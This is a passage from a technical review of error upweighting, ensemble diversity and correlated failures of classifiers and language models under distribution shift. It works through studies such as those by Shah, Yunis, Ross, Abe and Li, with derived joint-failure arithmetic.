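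The third classifier trained on images that the first gate and a second one had both passed along to it. Of the test images that reached it, both earlier classifiers had got 2,471 wrong, and the third got only 327 of these (13%) right. It got 30% right of the 201 images that both earlier classifiers had got right. Specialising in the leftover images therefore did not correct most of the shared failures, even on familiar inputs.

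The full cascade gave a wrong answer on 7.9% of images, compared with 37.5% for the first classifier alone. Most of this improvement came from declining to answer, which the cascade did for 28% of images. With only the first classifier and its gate, it would have been wrong on 5.5% of images but declined to answer on 41.7%. The two later classifiers added 1,436 right answers and 303 wrong ones.

All three classifiers were very small, with hidden layers of 32, 16 and 8 units. They had plenty of errors to learn from and probably too little capacity to fit every image. A larger network would leave fewer failures for a second model to train on, and those might be harder to correct. Aldomà and colleagues say that their method also works with more accurate models, but they did not test any.

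The experiment also did not include an ordinary pair, so it is unclear how many of the 1,425 corrections a new seed alone would have produced. The test images came from the same collection as the training images, so the experiment provides no evidence about how the pair would perform after a distribution shift.

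## Why do models trained on the same data share failures on unfamiliar inputs?

Neural networks tend to learn simple features rather than complex ones that predict the label equally well. This tendency, called simplicity bias, can lead two networks trained on the same data to learn the same shortcut.

Simplicity bias comes partly from how training treats examples that a network already gets right. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) gives the example of networks that recognise cows by the grass behind them. Once a network can get the right answer from the grass, training does little to make it learn about the cow. With cross-entropy loss and two classes, each example's influence on the network's score during training is proportional to the probability the network gives to the wrong label. That probability is 50% for a network that is guessing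 and 0.1% for one that is 99.9% sure of the right answer, so the influence becomes 500 times weaker. Giving the example nine times the weight would restore little of that influence.

### Simple and complex features

*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) measures a feature's simplicity by the smallest number of straight pieces that a decision boundary needs to classify as well as possible with that feature alone. For example, if a feature ranges from −1 to 1, and one class has only positive values and the other only negative ones, a single cut separates them. If the classes alternate in five bands, the classifier needs four cuts.

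They then made a dataset with 50 features per example, each of which predicted the label perfectly. One feature needed a single cut, and the other 49 each needed four. Fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks all relied on the single-cut feature alone. Randomising it reduced the networks to guessing, while randomising the other 49 did not affect their predictions. A wide network did the same when there were 249 four-cut features. The networks could learn the four-cut features, because they reached 100% accuracy with them when the single-cut feature was missing.

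Shah and colleagues also proved a version of this result for networks with one hidden layer, on data with a single-cut feature, a three-band feature and random noise. Gradient descent puts almost all the weight on the single-cut feature, even if the two classes are much further apart on the three-band feature.

All three kinds of network relied on the same simple feature, so they were vulnerable to essentially the same small change to their inputs. This change altered the simple feature and left the other features almost untouched. A second model with a different architecture would therefore have given little protection against it.

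### Digits and vehicles

Shah and colleagues tested the same idea on images. In their MNIST-CIFAR task, each image has a handwritten digit above a small photograph of a vehicle. One class always combines a 0 with a car, and the other combines a 1 with a truck. Either half is almost enough to identify the class, and a network trained on the vehicles alone was right 95.4% of the time.

Four standard convolutional networks trained on the combined images learned to use only the digits. Shah and colleagues scored how well each network ranked one class above the other, with 1 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. Every network still scored 1.00 when they shuffled the vehicles among the test images, but the scores fell to between 0.50 and 0.54 when they shuffled the digits. Yunis trained a smaller network on the same task and swapped the digits while keeping the labels fixed, which raised its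 error rate to nearly 100%.

Neither experiment counted joint failures, but their rates can be calculated if both networks use only the digits. The table assumes that a network using the digit always identifies it correctly, and that a network using the vehicle is right 95.4% of the time. The vehicle always determines the correct label.

| Test images | Joint failures, two digit readers | Joint failures, one digit reader and one vehicle reader |
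|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0% | 0% |
| Digits shuffled | 50% | 2.3% |
| Digits swapped | 100% | 4.6% |

The ratio to independence would not reveal the worst case, in which the digits are swapped and both digit readers have a 100% error rate. Their joint error rate and the product of their individual error rates are both 100%, so the ratio is 1.

A model that classifies images by their vehicles would complement one that uses the digits very well, but error upweighting is unlikely to produce it. A network that uses the digits makes almost no errors in training, so there is almost nothing to upweight. Held-out data would not help much either. Three of the networks had test accuracies of at least 99.9%, which leaves at most about ten failures in 10,000 test images. If those failures were badly written digits, the vehicles below them would still indicate the class, and weighting these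 images heavily might teach a second model to use the vehicles. But the second model could also memorise the ten images or get better at reading odd handwriting. Shah and colleagues did not try this. Yunis similarly criticises methods that repeat misclassified examples for ignoring what a model could still learn from the correctly classified ones. In Yunis's experiment, later networks began to use the vehicles when the training procedure blocked directions in the weights that earlier networks had relied on.

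Two wrong models always give the same answer when there are only two classes. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) reports an experiment with ten digits and ten kinds of object, where two wrong models could disagree. On test images that paired digits and objects at random, a ResNet-18 network gave the label that matched the digit about 99% of the time. The correct label was the object, so the network was wrong on about 90% of the images. If a second network did the same, the two would disagree on at most about 2% of the images, and a system that relied on disagreement to detect errors would miss nearly all of them.

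### When the shortcut is imperfect

If a shortcut sometimes fails in training, upweighting should have more failures to act on, but networks can memorise those examples. Shah and colleagues made the simple feature uninformative for 10% of examples, which limited its accuracy to 95%, and kept 49 complex features that were always right. The networks still ignored the complex features and had a test accuracy of about 95%. Their training accuracy was between 98.4% and 99.9% because they had memorised most of the examples on which the simple feature failed.

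Held-out errors would therefore reveal much more about this shortcut than training errors, which would reveal little. The model would fail on about 5% of new examples, and a complex feature would give the right answer on nearly all of them. This is a much better case for error upweighting than the digits and vehicles, though Shah and colleagues did not train a second model on the failures.

In another dataset, the simple feature was uninformative for half of the examples, which limited its accuracy to 75%. Networks trained with different random seeds all relied on this feature and misclassified the same examples, so combining three, five or ten of them left the accuracy at 75%. Two such networks fail together on 25% of inputs, four times the rate expected if their failures were independent. A shared shortcut can therefore cause joint failures even on familiar inputs.

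All of these datasets were artificial, and Shah and colleagues only conjecture that the same happens more widely. A photograph of a road sign contains many overlapping, sometimes unreliable cues, so networks may use several at once.

### How much do ordinary networks agree after a shift?

Researchers have measured agreement between networks on more realistic photographs. None of the networks in these studies learned from another's mistakes, so the results provide the baseline that a complementary pair has to beat but don't directly measure the effect of upweighting.

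If we plot the accuracy of many networks on familiar inputs against their accuracy after a shift, the points often lie close to a line. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) reports that, when this happens, the rate at which pairs of networks agree follows the same line. This holds for pairs with different architectures and for different stages of one training run. In other kinds of model, agreement and accuracy can follow different lines. The paper also cites an earlier finding that two networks with the same architecture but different seeds often agree on familiar inputs at about the same rate as each is right.

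Together, these two regularities imply a minimum rate of joint failure. Suppose that two networks each have accuracy p and also agree on a fraction p of the inputs. They disagree on the remaining 1 − p, which includes every input that only one of them gets right. Since the networks are equally accurate, the first fails alone on at most half of those disagreements, or (1 − p)/2. It fails on 1 − p of the inputs in total, so

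joint failure rate ≥ (1 − p)/2.

The second network therefore fails on at least half of the inputs that the first gets wrong. If accuracy falls from 95% on familiar inputs to 80% after a shift, and agreement falls with it, the minimum share of inputs that both networks get wrong rises from 2.5% to 10%. If the networks failed independently, those shares would be 0.25% and 4%. This is an inference about typical ordinary pairs, and it applies only to shifts where both regularities hold.

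*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether networks disagree more on unfamiliar inputs, where the training data constrain them less. It used ten ensembles trained on CIFAR-10 and three trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection. Each ensemble had five networks that differed only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples. The test images included new photographs collected in the same way as the originals, photographs of the same classes from another source, and images with added blur or fog.

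Abe and colleagues split an ensemble's uncertainty into the average uncertainty of its members and the diversity of their predictions. Suppose one classifier gives "stop sign" a 90% probability and another gives it 10%. Each has an uncertainty of 0.18 on the paper's scale, and the average of their predictions has an uncertainty of 0.50, so diversity accounts for the other 0.32. If both classifiers had given 90%, the diversity would be zero.

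Diversity was higher on the shifted images, as expected, but the individual networks were also less certain about them. Among images with the same average uncertainty, diversity was nearly the same before and after the shift. Any differences were at most a few percentage points or not statistically significant. This matters most for confident mistakes, because networks that are confident about an unfamiliar image show no more diversity than they do on familiar images with the same confidence. Abe and colleagues also found that an ensemble's accuracy after a shift was about what one would expect of a single network with the same accuracy on familiar inputs.

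These results concern predicted probabilities, so we can't calculate joint failure rates from them. The shifts may also have preserved most of the cues the networks relied on. A shift that removes a shared shortcut, as in the digit experiment, could produce far more agreement on wrong answers.

Pairs that differ in more than their seeds overlap less. *No One Representation to Rule Them All* (2021) measures "error inconsistency", the share of test examples that exactly one of two models gets right. If I is this share and the models' error rates are e1 and e2, then

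joint failure rate = (e1 + e2 − I)/2.

For two models with 20% error rates, raising the inconsistency I from 20% to 30% halves the joint failure rate from 10% to 5%. The paper reports that inconsistency was lowest for networks that differed only in their starting weights and grew as the training methods diverged, up to networks trained on different datasets. This fits with Sharkey and Sharkey's engine experiments, where using different measurements reduced the networks' shared failures much more than using different starting weights did. Error upweighting usually keeps the same data and architecture and changes only how much each example counts in training, so it is probably more like changing the starting weights than changing the dataset, although how far it changes the second model depends on the training method.

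### Shared errors in language models

Newer studies compare language models from different companies to test whether separate development is enough to prevent shared failures. The models' training data overlap to an unknown extent, so we can't tell exactly which questions are unfamiliar to them. These are also ordinary models, not ones trained to give more weight to examples another model got wrong.

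*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same answer when both are wrong, using several collections of questions, the largest of which covers 349 models. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3, were both wrong on about 22% of the questions in one collection and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. The paper found no publicly stated relationship between the two. More accurate models also tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so improving each model separately may reduce the number of failures but make the remaining ones harder to detect by looking for disagreement.

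*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4%, so all 15 failed together on only 1.6%. On about 14% of questions, at least one model chose the right answer but the majority vote did not.

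Generated programs allow a more direct count of joint failures. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) had 12 language models write solutions to 224 programming problems in five languages. They discarded programs that failed basic tests and paired up the rest. They scored each pair by how many standard deviations its number of joint failures was above the number expected if the two programs failed independently.

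The average score was 2.04 on ordinary tests and 3.39 on edge cases, such as inputs of the maximum allowed size. Most of this increase could come from having more tests, rather than from programs sharing more failures on unusual inputs. For a fixed correlation between two programs' failures, the score grows in proportion to √(T − 1), where T is the number of tests. Each problem had 10 ordinary tests and an average of 20.6 edge cases, so the score would rise from 2.04 to about 3.0 even if the correlation stayed the same.

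Failures overlapped less between programs from different models than between programs from the same model, especially on edge cases. Changing the prompt made almost no difference to the overlap. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the improvement expected if failures were independent. When all five programs came from the same model, voting produced only 24% of the expected improvement.

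In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's missile-interception experiment with AI systems in place of students. Of the 48 programs that passed 200 screening tests, 27 made no errors on a million further inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. Many of these failures occurred because programs calculated the circle that passes through three points, when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. The two circles are the same for some triangles but differ when one angle is obtuse, so a program with this mistake could still pass the screening. Majority voting among three programs still reduced the average number of failures to 131, from 387 for single programs.

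Choosing models that behave differently can also reduce shared failures. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, measured the similarity of 38 models by how well a compression program could exploit patterns shared by their answers to open-ended prompts. They then measured how often each pair gave the same wrong answers on ten separate benchmarks. On a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure fell from 0.167 for the most similar pairs to 0.086 for the least similar, which is still above chance. Less similar pairs tended to share fewer failures on all ten benchmarks, even after accounting for the models' abilities and how similar their answers were in meaning.

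### When a new seed is enough

Simplicity bias leads networks to the same feature every time only if one feature is clearly the simplest. Shah and colleagues also made a dataset in which every feature needed four cuts, and networks with different seeds relied on different features. Each network had a test accuracy of about 75% because the training set was small. Combining five networks improved accuracy by about 15%, and combining ten improved it by about 20%. The test inputs were familiar, but the result suggests that changing only the seed could change how a network behaves under a shift. If a shift scrambled one feature, the networks that relied on it would become less accurate, while those that relied on other features would not. Researchers call a problem underspecified when the training data leave this kind of choice open.

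Yunis found further evidence that different seeds lead to different features. A linear classifier trained on an unfamiliar task did much better with the internal signals of ten separately trained networks than with those of a single network four times as wide. The ten networks must therefore have contained useful information that the single network lacked. However, the classifier had new labels to learn from. The networks might not use the extra information in their own answers, so they could still fail together.

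The rate at which ordinary pairs fail together can vary widely. In the earlier example of the sun-bleached stop sign, suppose that networks relying on colour always misread the sign and those relying on shape never do. If colour is clearly simpler, every network relies on it and every ordinary pair fails together. If seeds lead to colour and shape equally often, only a quarter of ordinary pairs fail together. Upweighting has the most room to improve on an ordinary pair when colour is clearly simpler, but there may then be no errors to upweight.

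## What happened when complementary models were tested under distribution shift?

Yunis ran one of the most direct tests of error upweighting under a domain shift. The test used six small language models, trained in sequence to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in BabiStories, a collection of simple stories. After the first model, training gave more weight to tokens that an earlier model had predicted badly. Yunis tested the models on text from Simple English Wikipedia, which shares much of the stories' vocabulary but covers different topics.

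At each training step, the procedure picks one of the earlier models at random. If that model gave the correct token a probability p, the token's weight is

w = 1 + γ(1 − p),

where γ sets the strength of the upweighting. The weights are then rescaled to add up to 1 in each passage. With γ = 1, a token that the earlier model gave a 10% probability has a weight of 1.9 before rescaling, and one that it gave 90% has a weight of 1.1. Yunis tried values of γ from 0.01 to 10. Even at 10, no token can count more than 11 times as much as another in the same passage.

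Another version gives the same extra weight to a chosen share of the worst-predicted tokens in each passage, so that huge but unlearnable errors don't dominate. Yunis compared both versions with an ordinary ensemble, whose six models differed only in their random seeds, and with several other ways of making models differ. The table gives the cross-entropy (lower is better) of each ensemble's averaged predictions on Wikipedia.

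| Ensemble | Cross-entropy on Wikipedia |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.68 ± 0.02 |
| More weight on larger errors | 7.66 ± 0.01 |
| Extra weight on the worst-predicted tokens | 7.65 ± 0.02 |
| More weight on tokens an earlier model was unsure about | 7.65 ± 0.03 |
| Reward for different predictions (best version) | 7.66 ± 0.02 |
| Penalty for similar internal signals (best version) | 7.69 ± 0.01 |

Yunis found no significant difference between the error-weighted ensembles and the ordinary one. A fall in loss from 7.68 to 7.65 means the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 1 in 2,160 to 1 in 2,100. The weighted ensembles' figures are also the best from a search over settings. For what appear to be the same uncertainty-weighted models, combined in the same way, Yunis reports 7.65 in one comparison and 7.68 in another, so a difference of 0.03 could easily be noise.

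Yunis suggests this result arose because the hard tokens may define much the same task as the whole dataset. Cross-entropy is already highest on badly predicted tokens, so ordinary training concentrates on them, and extra weight may lead to a similar solution. The fading of weights in the earlier class-weight experiments can't explain this result, because no language model can predict every next token correctly.

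Combining the models was also difficult, because a model that disagrees with the others may be the only one that is right or the only one that is wrong. Yunis tried weighting each model by its uncertainty or by how far its prediction was from the group's, and the cross-entropy stayed between 7.67 and 7.69.

Yunis deliberately kept all the training text in every round. The Bonsai method, which Zhang and colleagues proposed in 2022 for simpler image tasks, trains each new model on fewer examples by pruning the training set. Yunis argues that pruning can create new shortcuts. Suppose a road-sign classifier's main failures are stop signs at night. If engineers remove the photographs it gets right, nearly every dark photograph left will show a stop sign, and a second model could learn to call any dark sign a stop sign. That model would correct the known failures without learning anything about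 stop signs that could help in snow. The later classifiers in the German road-sign cascade faced a similar risk because they trained only on the images that earlier stages passed on.

### Making networks use different features

Yunis had more success on images with methods that do not use the earlier models' errors. In one experiment, ten ResNet-18 networks learned from small photographs in 10 ImageNet classes. Training penalized each new network if its internal signals grouped images the same way as an earlier network's. A linear classifier was then trained on the signals of all ten networks to sort CIFAR-100 images into 100 classes. Its accuracy was 35.7%, compared with 29.8% for an ordinary ensemble of ten.

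This is a much larger gain than any in the language experiment, but it doesn't show whether the networks failed together less often. The linear classifier was trained on labelled CIFAR-100 images, so the result shows how much useful information the signals contained. The networks never classified the new images themselves. The same penalty did not help the language models. Their internal signals became less alike, but the gradients computed from their predictions during training stayed similar. Yunis concluded that the models had satisfied the penalty without changing their predictions much.

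The experiment on paired digits and vehicles gives clearer evidence about joint failures. After training each network, Yunis found the three strongest directions in the weights of every layer except the last, and blocked later networks from using them. The early networks got nearly 100% of the test images wrong when their digits were swapped, while the later ones got below 50% wrong. Swapping the vehicles had almost no effect on the early networks, but the later ones got over 70% of the images wrong.

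Two models cannot both fail more often than the better one fails. With the digits swapped, an early and a late network therefore fail together on less than half of the images, compared with nearly all for two early networks. With the vehicles swapped, joint failures are rare because the early network is nearly always right. Yunis did not count joint failures, so these limits come from each network's error rate.

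Error upweighting would have had almost no errors to work with on this task, but blocking directions also had drawbacks. The late networks made more errors on familiar images, and the method barely helped the larger ResNet-18 networks, which scored 30.4% on the CIFAR-100 test. The ResNet-18 networks' internal signals were about as similar to one another as those in an ordinary ensemble. Yunis suspects that these networks relearned the same features and stored them in a different arrangement.

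### AdaBoost on unusual examples

Ross and colleagues tested AdaBoost itself under a shift. On five standard datasets, they trained small networks on the half of the examples closest to the centre of the data and tested them on the more extreme half. The table gives the average area under the curve (AUC) over ten runs. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Amended cross-entropy, like negative correlation learning, rewards networks for making different predictions on the training data. Local independence training, described earlier, penalises networks for responding to the same small changes in an input.

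| Ensemble | Mushroom | Ionosphere | Sonar | SPECTF | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| AdaBoost | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Negative correlation learning | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Amended cross-entropy | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Local independence training | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.87 |

Ross and colleagues argue that ensembles often do poorly under mild drift if their training only encourages different predictions on the training data. But AdaBoost matched the ordinary ensemble on all five datasets. Negative correlation learning did better than the ordinary ensemble on two datasets and worse on two. Amended cross-entropy did much worse on SPECTF, a set of heart scans, although its scores there varied widely between runs.

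Local independence training made clear gains on two datasets, but the comparison somewhat favours it. Ross and colleagues chose each method's settings using other examples from the extreme half, so the test shift was not entirely new. They could choose among 80 combinations of settings for local independence training but only five ensemble sizes for AdaBoost.

On the electricity data, the methods differed greatly in how much their networks' errors overlapped, which the AUC doesn't show. The ordinary networks' errors had a correlation of 1 after rounding, so those networks failed on almost exactly the same examples. For AdaBoost's networks, the correlation was 0.3, compared with 0.2 when Ross and colleagues split the data at random, so that the test examples resembled the training examples. Most of the reduction in correlation therefore persisted on the unusual examples. This comparison comes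 close to directly measuring whether complementary failures survive a shift, but it uses only one dataset, and the networks in the two tests were trained on different examples.

The paper gives no error correlation for AdaBoost on the other four datasets, possibly because there was no second network to compare. AdaBoost has nothing to reweight once a network classifies every training example correctly. This could also explain why AdaBoost's scores were so close to the ordinary ensemble's.

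A lower correlation does not guarantee fewer joint failures, because the individual models may also have become less accurate. If two models both have error rate e and their errors have correlation ρ, then

joint failure rate = e² + ρe(1 − e).

Suppose two ordinary networks each fail on 20% of examples, and their failures have a correlation of 1. They then fail together on 20% of examples. Two networks with the same error rate but a correlation of 0.3 fail together on only 8.8%. But if training on reweighted data raises each network's error rate to 35% and the correlation is still 0.3, they fail together on 19.1%, barely less than the ordinary pair. Ross and colleagues report scores for whole ensembles on the electricity test, so we can't tell which case is closer to what happened.

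The same thing happened on familiar inputs when both ensembles predicted deaths in intensive care from over a million records. The error correlation was about 0 for AdaBoost and 0.9 for the ordinary ensemble, but their AUCs were 0.752 and 0.750. With 1,000 training records, AdaBoost had a lower error correlation, 0.6 compared with 0.8, but a slightly worse AUC.

### Rewarding disagreement

Some methods reward an ensemble's members for making different predictions, whether or not the other members are wrong. *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2023) tested four such rewards in a study of 574 ensembles, most with four networks each. The rewards improved accuracy in about three quarters of the ensembles of small networks. Among 134 ensembles of large networks, they reduced accuracy in 61% and improved it in 10%. On ImageNet, the strongest reward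 lowered the accuracy of an ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks from 71.5% to 70.2%.

Abe and colleagues then tested the CIFAR-10 ensembles on CIFAR10.1, a newer test set drawn from the same larger image collection as CIFAR-10, and found the same pattern. The shift is mild, so the result may not extend to changes such as snow or fog.

Large networks classify most images correctly with high confidence, so a reward for disagreement mostly changes correct answers. Abe and colleagues looked at the test images on which ensembles trained with this reward disagreed most and found that an ordinary ensemble would have classified most of them correctly. Error upweighting is more selective because it uses the labels to find mistakes.

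The ensemble's accuracy can fall without an increase in joint failures, because when one of two networks changes a right answer to a wrong one, the other can still be right. A car that slows down when its classifiers disagree would then slow down more often but miss no more signs.

Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection*, rewarded networks in an ensemble for disagreeing on training images. The reward for each image was proportional to the ensemble's current loss on it, so disagreement counted most where the ensemble did worst. Every network also learned the correct labels in the usual way, but the additional reward was for giving different answers, whether or not they were right.

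The networks shared a large pretrained model, and only its last two layers were trained. On ImageNet-R, which contains drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, a single ordinary network was right 44.7% of the time. An ensemble of five networks trained to disagree on hard images reached 48.7%, and an ensemble of 50 reached 53.8%. These ensembles also did better than ordinary ones, although the best individual network in each was no better than the best from the ordinary ensembles. This suggests that the gain came from combining networks whose errors overlapped less, but Rubinstein and colleagues did not measure that overlap directly. The shared model had also been trained on a larger image collection, so some kinds of image in the test may not have been entirely new to it.

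In their experiments on detecting unfamiliar images, networks that disagreed with each other still failed together. With the settings that worked best for detecting blurred and otherwise corrupted images, the five networks gave five different labels to nearly every image, including ordinary ImageNet photographs, and the ensemble's accuracy on those photographs was 1%. When all five labels differ, at most one can be right, so at least four of the networks are wrong, and at least six of the ten possible pairs fail together on that image.

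In *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity*, Rosales, Munoz and Paulitsch (2023) built on Littlewood and Miller's idea that different design choices can lead to different failures. They added lines, water drops, checkerboards and cloudy patterns to ImageNet photographs. Lines reduced the accuracy of ResNet-50, a convolutional network, from 75.9% to 35.0%, and that of Swin-tiny, a transformer of about the same size, from 81.3% to 55.3%.

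Rosales and colleagues also trained ensembles with several variants of negative correlation learning. The most resilient ensembles came from a loss that balanced each network's accuracy against the accuracy of their combined prediction. This resembles error upweighting in that the combined part of the loss pushes each network hardest on inputs the ensemble gets wrong. But the networks train together, rather than on a fixed set of failures from a finished primary model.

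Rosales and colleagues trained 14 models separately, formed all 364 possible ensembles of three, and tested them on ordinary photographs. In most ensembles, the majority vote was less accurate than the best member alone. Ensembles tended to improve less on their best member when their members disagreed more often.

### Why an average can hide joint failures

How often two models fail together can vary widely, even when their individual accuracies are fixed. On the photographs with lines, ResNet-50 fails on 65.0% and Swin-tiny on 44.7%, so the two could fail together on anything from 9.8% to 44.7% of the images.

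The combined system's average loss also doesn't show whether its models fail together on unseen inputs. A hypothetical test could compare two pairs of two-class models on two equally common kinds of input. Each pair averages its models' predicted probabilities, and a model fails if it assigns the correct label a probability below 50%.

| | Probabilities of the correct label, daytime signs | Probabilities of the correct label, night signs | Joint failures | Average cross-entropy |
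|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar models | 90% and 90% | 10% and 10% | 50% | 1.20 |
| Complementary models | 55% and 5% | 5% and 55% | 0% | 1.20 |

The complementary models never fail together, but their average loss is the same as that of the similar models. They give the correct label an average probability of 30% on every sign, so their averaged prediction is always wrong, while the similar models' averaged prediction is right half the time. A car that relied on the averaged prediction would do better with the similar models. A car that slowed down whenever its two classifiers disagreed would avoid every wrong answer with the complementary models, but it would have to slow down for every sign.

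Cross-entropy can also change while a model's prediction remains wrong. If the probability of the correct token falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, the loss rises by 2.3, but a wrong prediction stays wrong. In Yunis's Wikipedia test, the typical probability of the correct token was about 1 in 2,000, so much of the loss probably came from tokens that most of the models got wrong. Small changes in the probabilities of those tokens could affect the loss more than a change in the number of joint failures. The nearly equal losses are therefore evidence that error upweighting did little to improve the ensemble's averaged predictions, but they don't show whether pairs of models failed together more or less often.

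The table below compares the designs of these experiments. "From training" means the models did not train on the shifted data, and "tuning" means choosing settings.

| Study | Trained on a model's errors? | Shift held out? | Compared with an ordinary ensemble? | Reported joint failures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yunis, stories to Wikipedia | Yes | From training | Yes | No |
| Yunis, ImageNet to CIFAR-100 | No | No, a linear classifier trained on CIFAR-100 | Yes | No |
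| Yunis, digits and vehicles | No | From training | No, but the first network trained normally | No, but the error rates set limits |
| Ross and colleagues, AdaBoost | Yes | From training but not tuning | Yes | No, but gave an error correlation for one dataset |
| Abe and colleagues, CIFAR10.1 | No | From training and tuning | Yes | No |
| Rubinstein and colleagues | Partly, by rewarding disagreement on high-loss images | From training | Yes | No |
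| Rosales and colleagues | No | From training | Included separately trained models of different designs | Measured disagreement on familiar images |

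## Does repairing observed failures create or leave failures elsewhere?

A second model trained on the primary model's failures may make new errors on inputs that the primary model gets right. It may also leave some of the primary model's failures uncorrected, and only these are joint failures.

New errors appear as disagreements between the two classifiers, and a car can respond to a disagreement by slowing down. The errors do more harm if the car averages the two predictions or relies on the second classifier alone.

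Joint failures can still move from one kind of input to another, as in the earlier example of snow and fog. This happens if, compared with a model trained with a new seed, the second model corrects more of the primary model's failures on one kind of input but fewer on another.

### New errors after a model update

Replacing a model with a more accurate one can also introduce new errors. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) call these errors "negative flips", meaning inputs that the old model classified correctly and the new one gets wrong. Replacing AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the far more accurate ResNet-152 still produced negative flips on 3% of ImageNet's validation images. Two ResNet-152 networks that differed only in their starting weights were each right on 78.3% of the images, but on 10.4% only one of them was right. Replacing one of these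 networks with the other would produce negative flips on about half of those, or 5.2% of all images.

Every error of the second model is either a negative flip or a joint failure, so

joint failure rate = second model's error rate − negative flip rate.

The two ResNet-152 networks therefore failed together on about 16.5% of the images, compared with the 4.7% expected if their failures were independent.

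Yan and colleagues tried to prevent negative flips in smaller networks. One method reversed error upweighting by giving more weight to training images that the old network got right. Another, focal distillation, trained the new network to imitate the old one's outputs, especially on those images. The old network's error rate was 30.2%, and the last column below is calculated from the formula.

| Training of the second network | Error rate | Negative flips | Joint failures |
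|---|---|---|---|
| New seed only | 30.3% | 6.4% | 23.9% |
| More weight on the old network's successes | 29.3% | 5.7% | 23.6% |
| Focal distillation | 30.5% | 2.4% | 28.1% |

Focal distillation prevented most of the negative flips but increased joint failures. If the second network's error rate stays the same, reducing one must increase the other, because each of its errors is either a negative flip or a joint failure. A method that makes updates safer can therefore make a pair of models less able to correct for each other's errors.

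Reweighting changed little on ImageNet. On iNaturalist, another image collection, it raised negative flips from 7.8% to 11.1% and the error rate from 41.1% to 45.5%. Yan and colleagues found it hard to choose a weight large enough to matter but small enough that the network did not memorise the images. Upweighting errors might work better than upweighting successes, but these results suggest that example weights give engineers only loose control over which new images a network gets wrong.

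Replacing each network with an ensemble also reduced negative flips to 1.7%. But the old and new ensembles still failed together on 24.3% of the images, about as many as two single networks did. Averaging mainly removed errors that only the old or only the new model made.

### Repairing one shortcut out of two

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) tests what happens when training data contains two shortcuts and a method corrects for one of them. Each image in its UrbanCars dataset shows a car pasted onto a background, with another object beside it. The task is to tell "urban" cars, such as sedans, from "country" cars, such as trucks. In training, 95% of urban cars have an urban background, such as an alley, and 95% have an urban object, such as a fire hydrant. Country cars have rural backgrounds and rural objects, such as cows, at the same rates.

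Both shortcuts point to the correct label in 90.25% of the training images. Each is reversed on its own in 4.75%, and both are reversed in 0.25%. The test images contain every combination equally often, which is a subpopulation shift because even the rarest combination appears in the training images.

Li and colleagues measured the gap between a network's accuracy on familiar images and its accuracy when one or both shortcuts were reversed. Seven of ten existing methods that worked without shortcut labels made the network more vulnerable to reversing at least one shortcut. Four other methods used shortcut labels to reweight or resample the training images, and all four narrowed every gap when they had labels for both shortcuts. When they had labels only for the background, they widened the gap for reversed objects from 11 points to between 14 and 36. Labels only for the objects widened the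 background gap from 15 points to between 19 and 60.

One of the ten methods was Just Train Twice, which gives extra weight to the examples that a network got wrong when its training was stopped early. *Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) repeated the test on a rebuilt version of UrbanCars and also tested the method on photographs of birds pasted onto land or water, some with a watermark. The background and the watermark were both shortcuts in the bird photographs. The table gives error rates calculated from the published accuracies. "Second shortcut" means the object for cars and the watermark for birds.

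| Dataset and training | Background reversed | Second shortcut reversed | Both reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars (Li and colleagues), ordinary | 17.7% | 13.6% | 71.6% |
| Cars (Li and colleagues), errors after one epoch | 12.2% | 17.4% | 44.2% |
| Cars (Li and colleagues), errors after two epochs | 28.7% | 10.7% | 57.5% |
| Cars (Alavi), ordinary | 9.8% | 11.6% | 62.9% |
| Cars (Alavi), errors after one epoch | 9.0% | 24.2% | 24.3% |
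| Birds (Alavi), ordinary | 8.3% | 2.7% | 34.1% |
| Birds (Alavi), Just Train Twice | 3.3% | 13.4% | 17.8% |

In every comparison, upweighting lowered the error rate when both shortcuts were reversed but raised it when only a particular one was. Which one depended on how long the first network had trained before its errors were collected. After one epoch, Li and colleagues' first network made predictions that matched the background on 83% of balanced validation images and the object on 61%. Its errors were therefore mostly cars on unusual backgrounds, and upweighting them made the final network rely more on objects. After two epochs, the first network's predictions matched each shortcut about 71% of the time, and upweighting its errors made the final network rely less on objects and more on backgrounds.

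A smaller gap can be misleading when a method also lowers accuracy on familiar images. In Alavi's version of UrbanCars, Just Train Twice reduced the background gap from 8.3 points to 1.2, mainly because accuracy on familiar images fell from 98.5% to 92.2%. The error rate on images with uncommon backgrounds barely changed.

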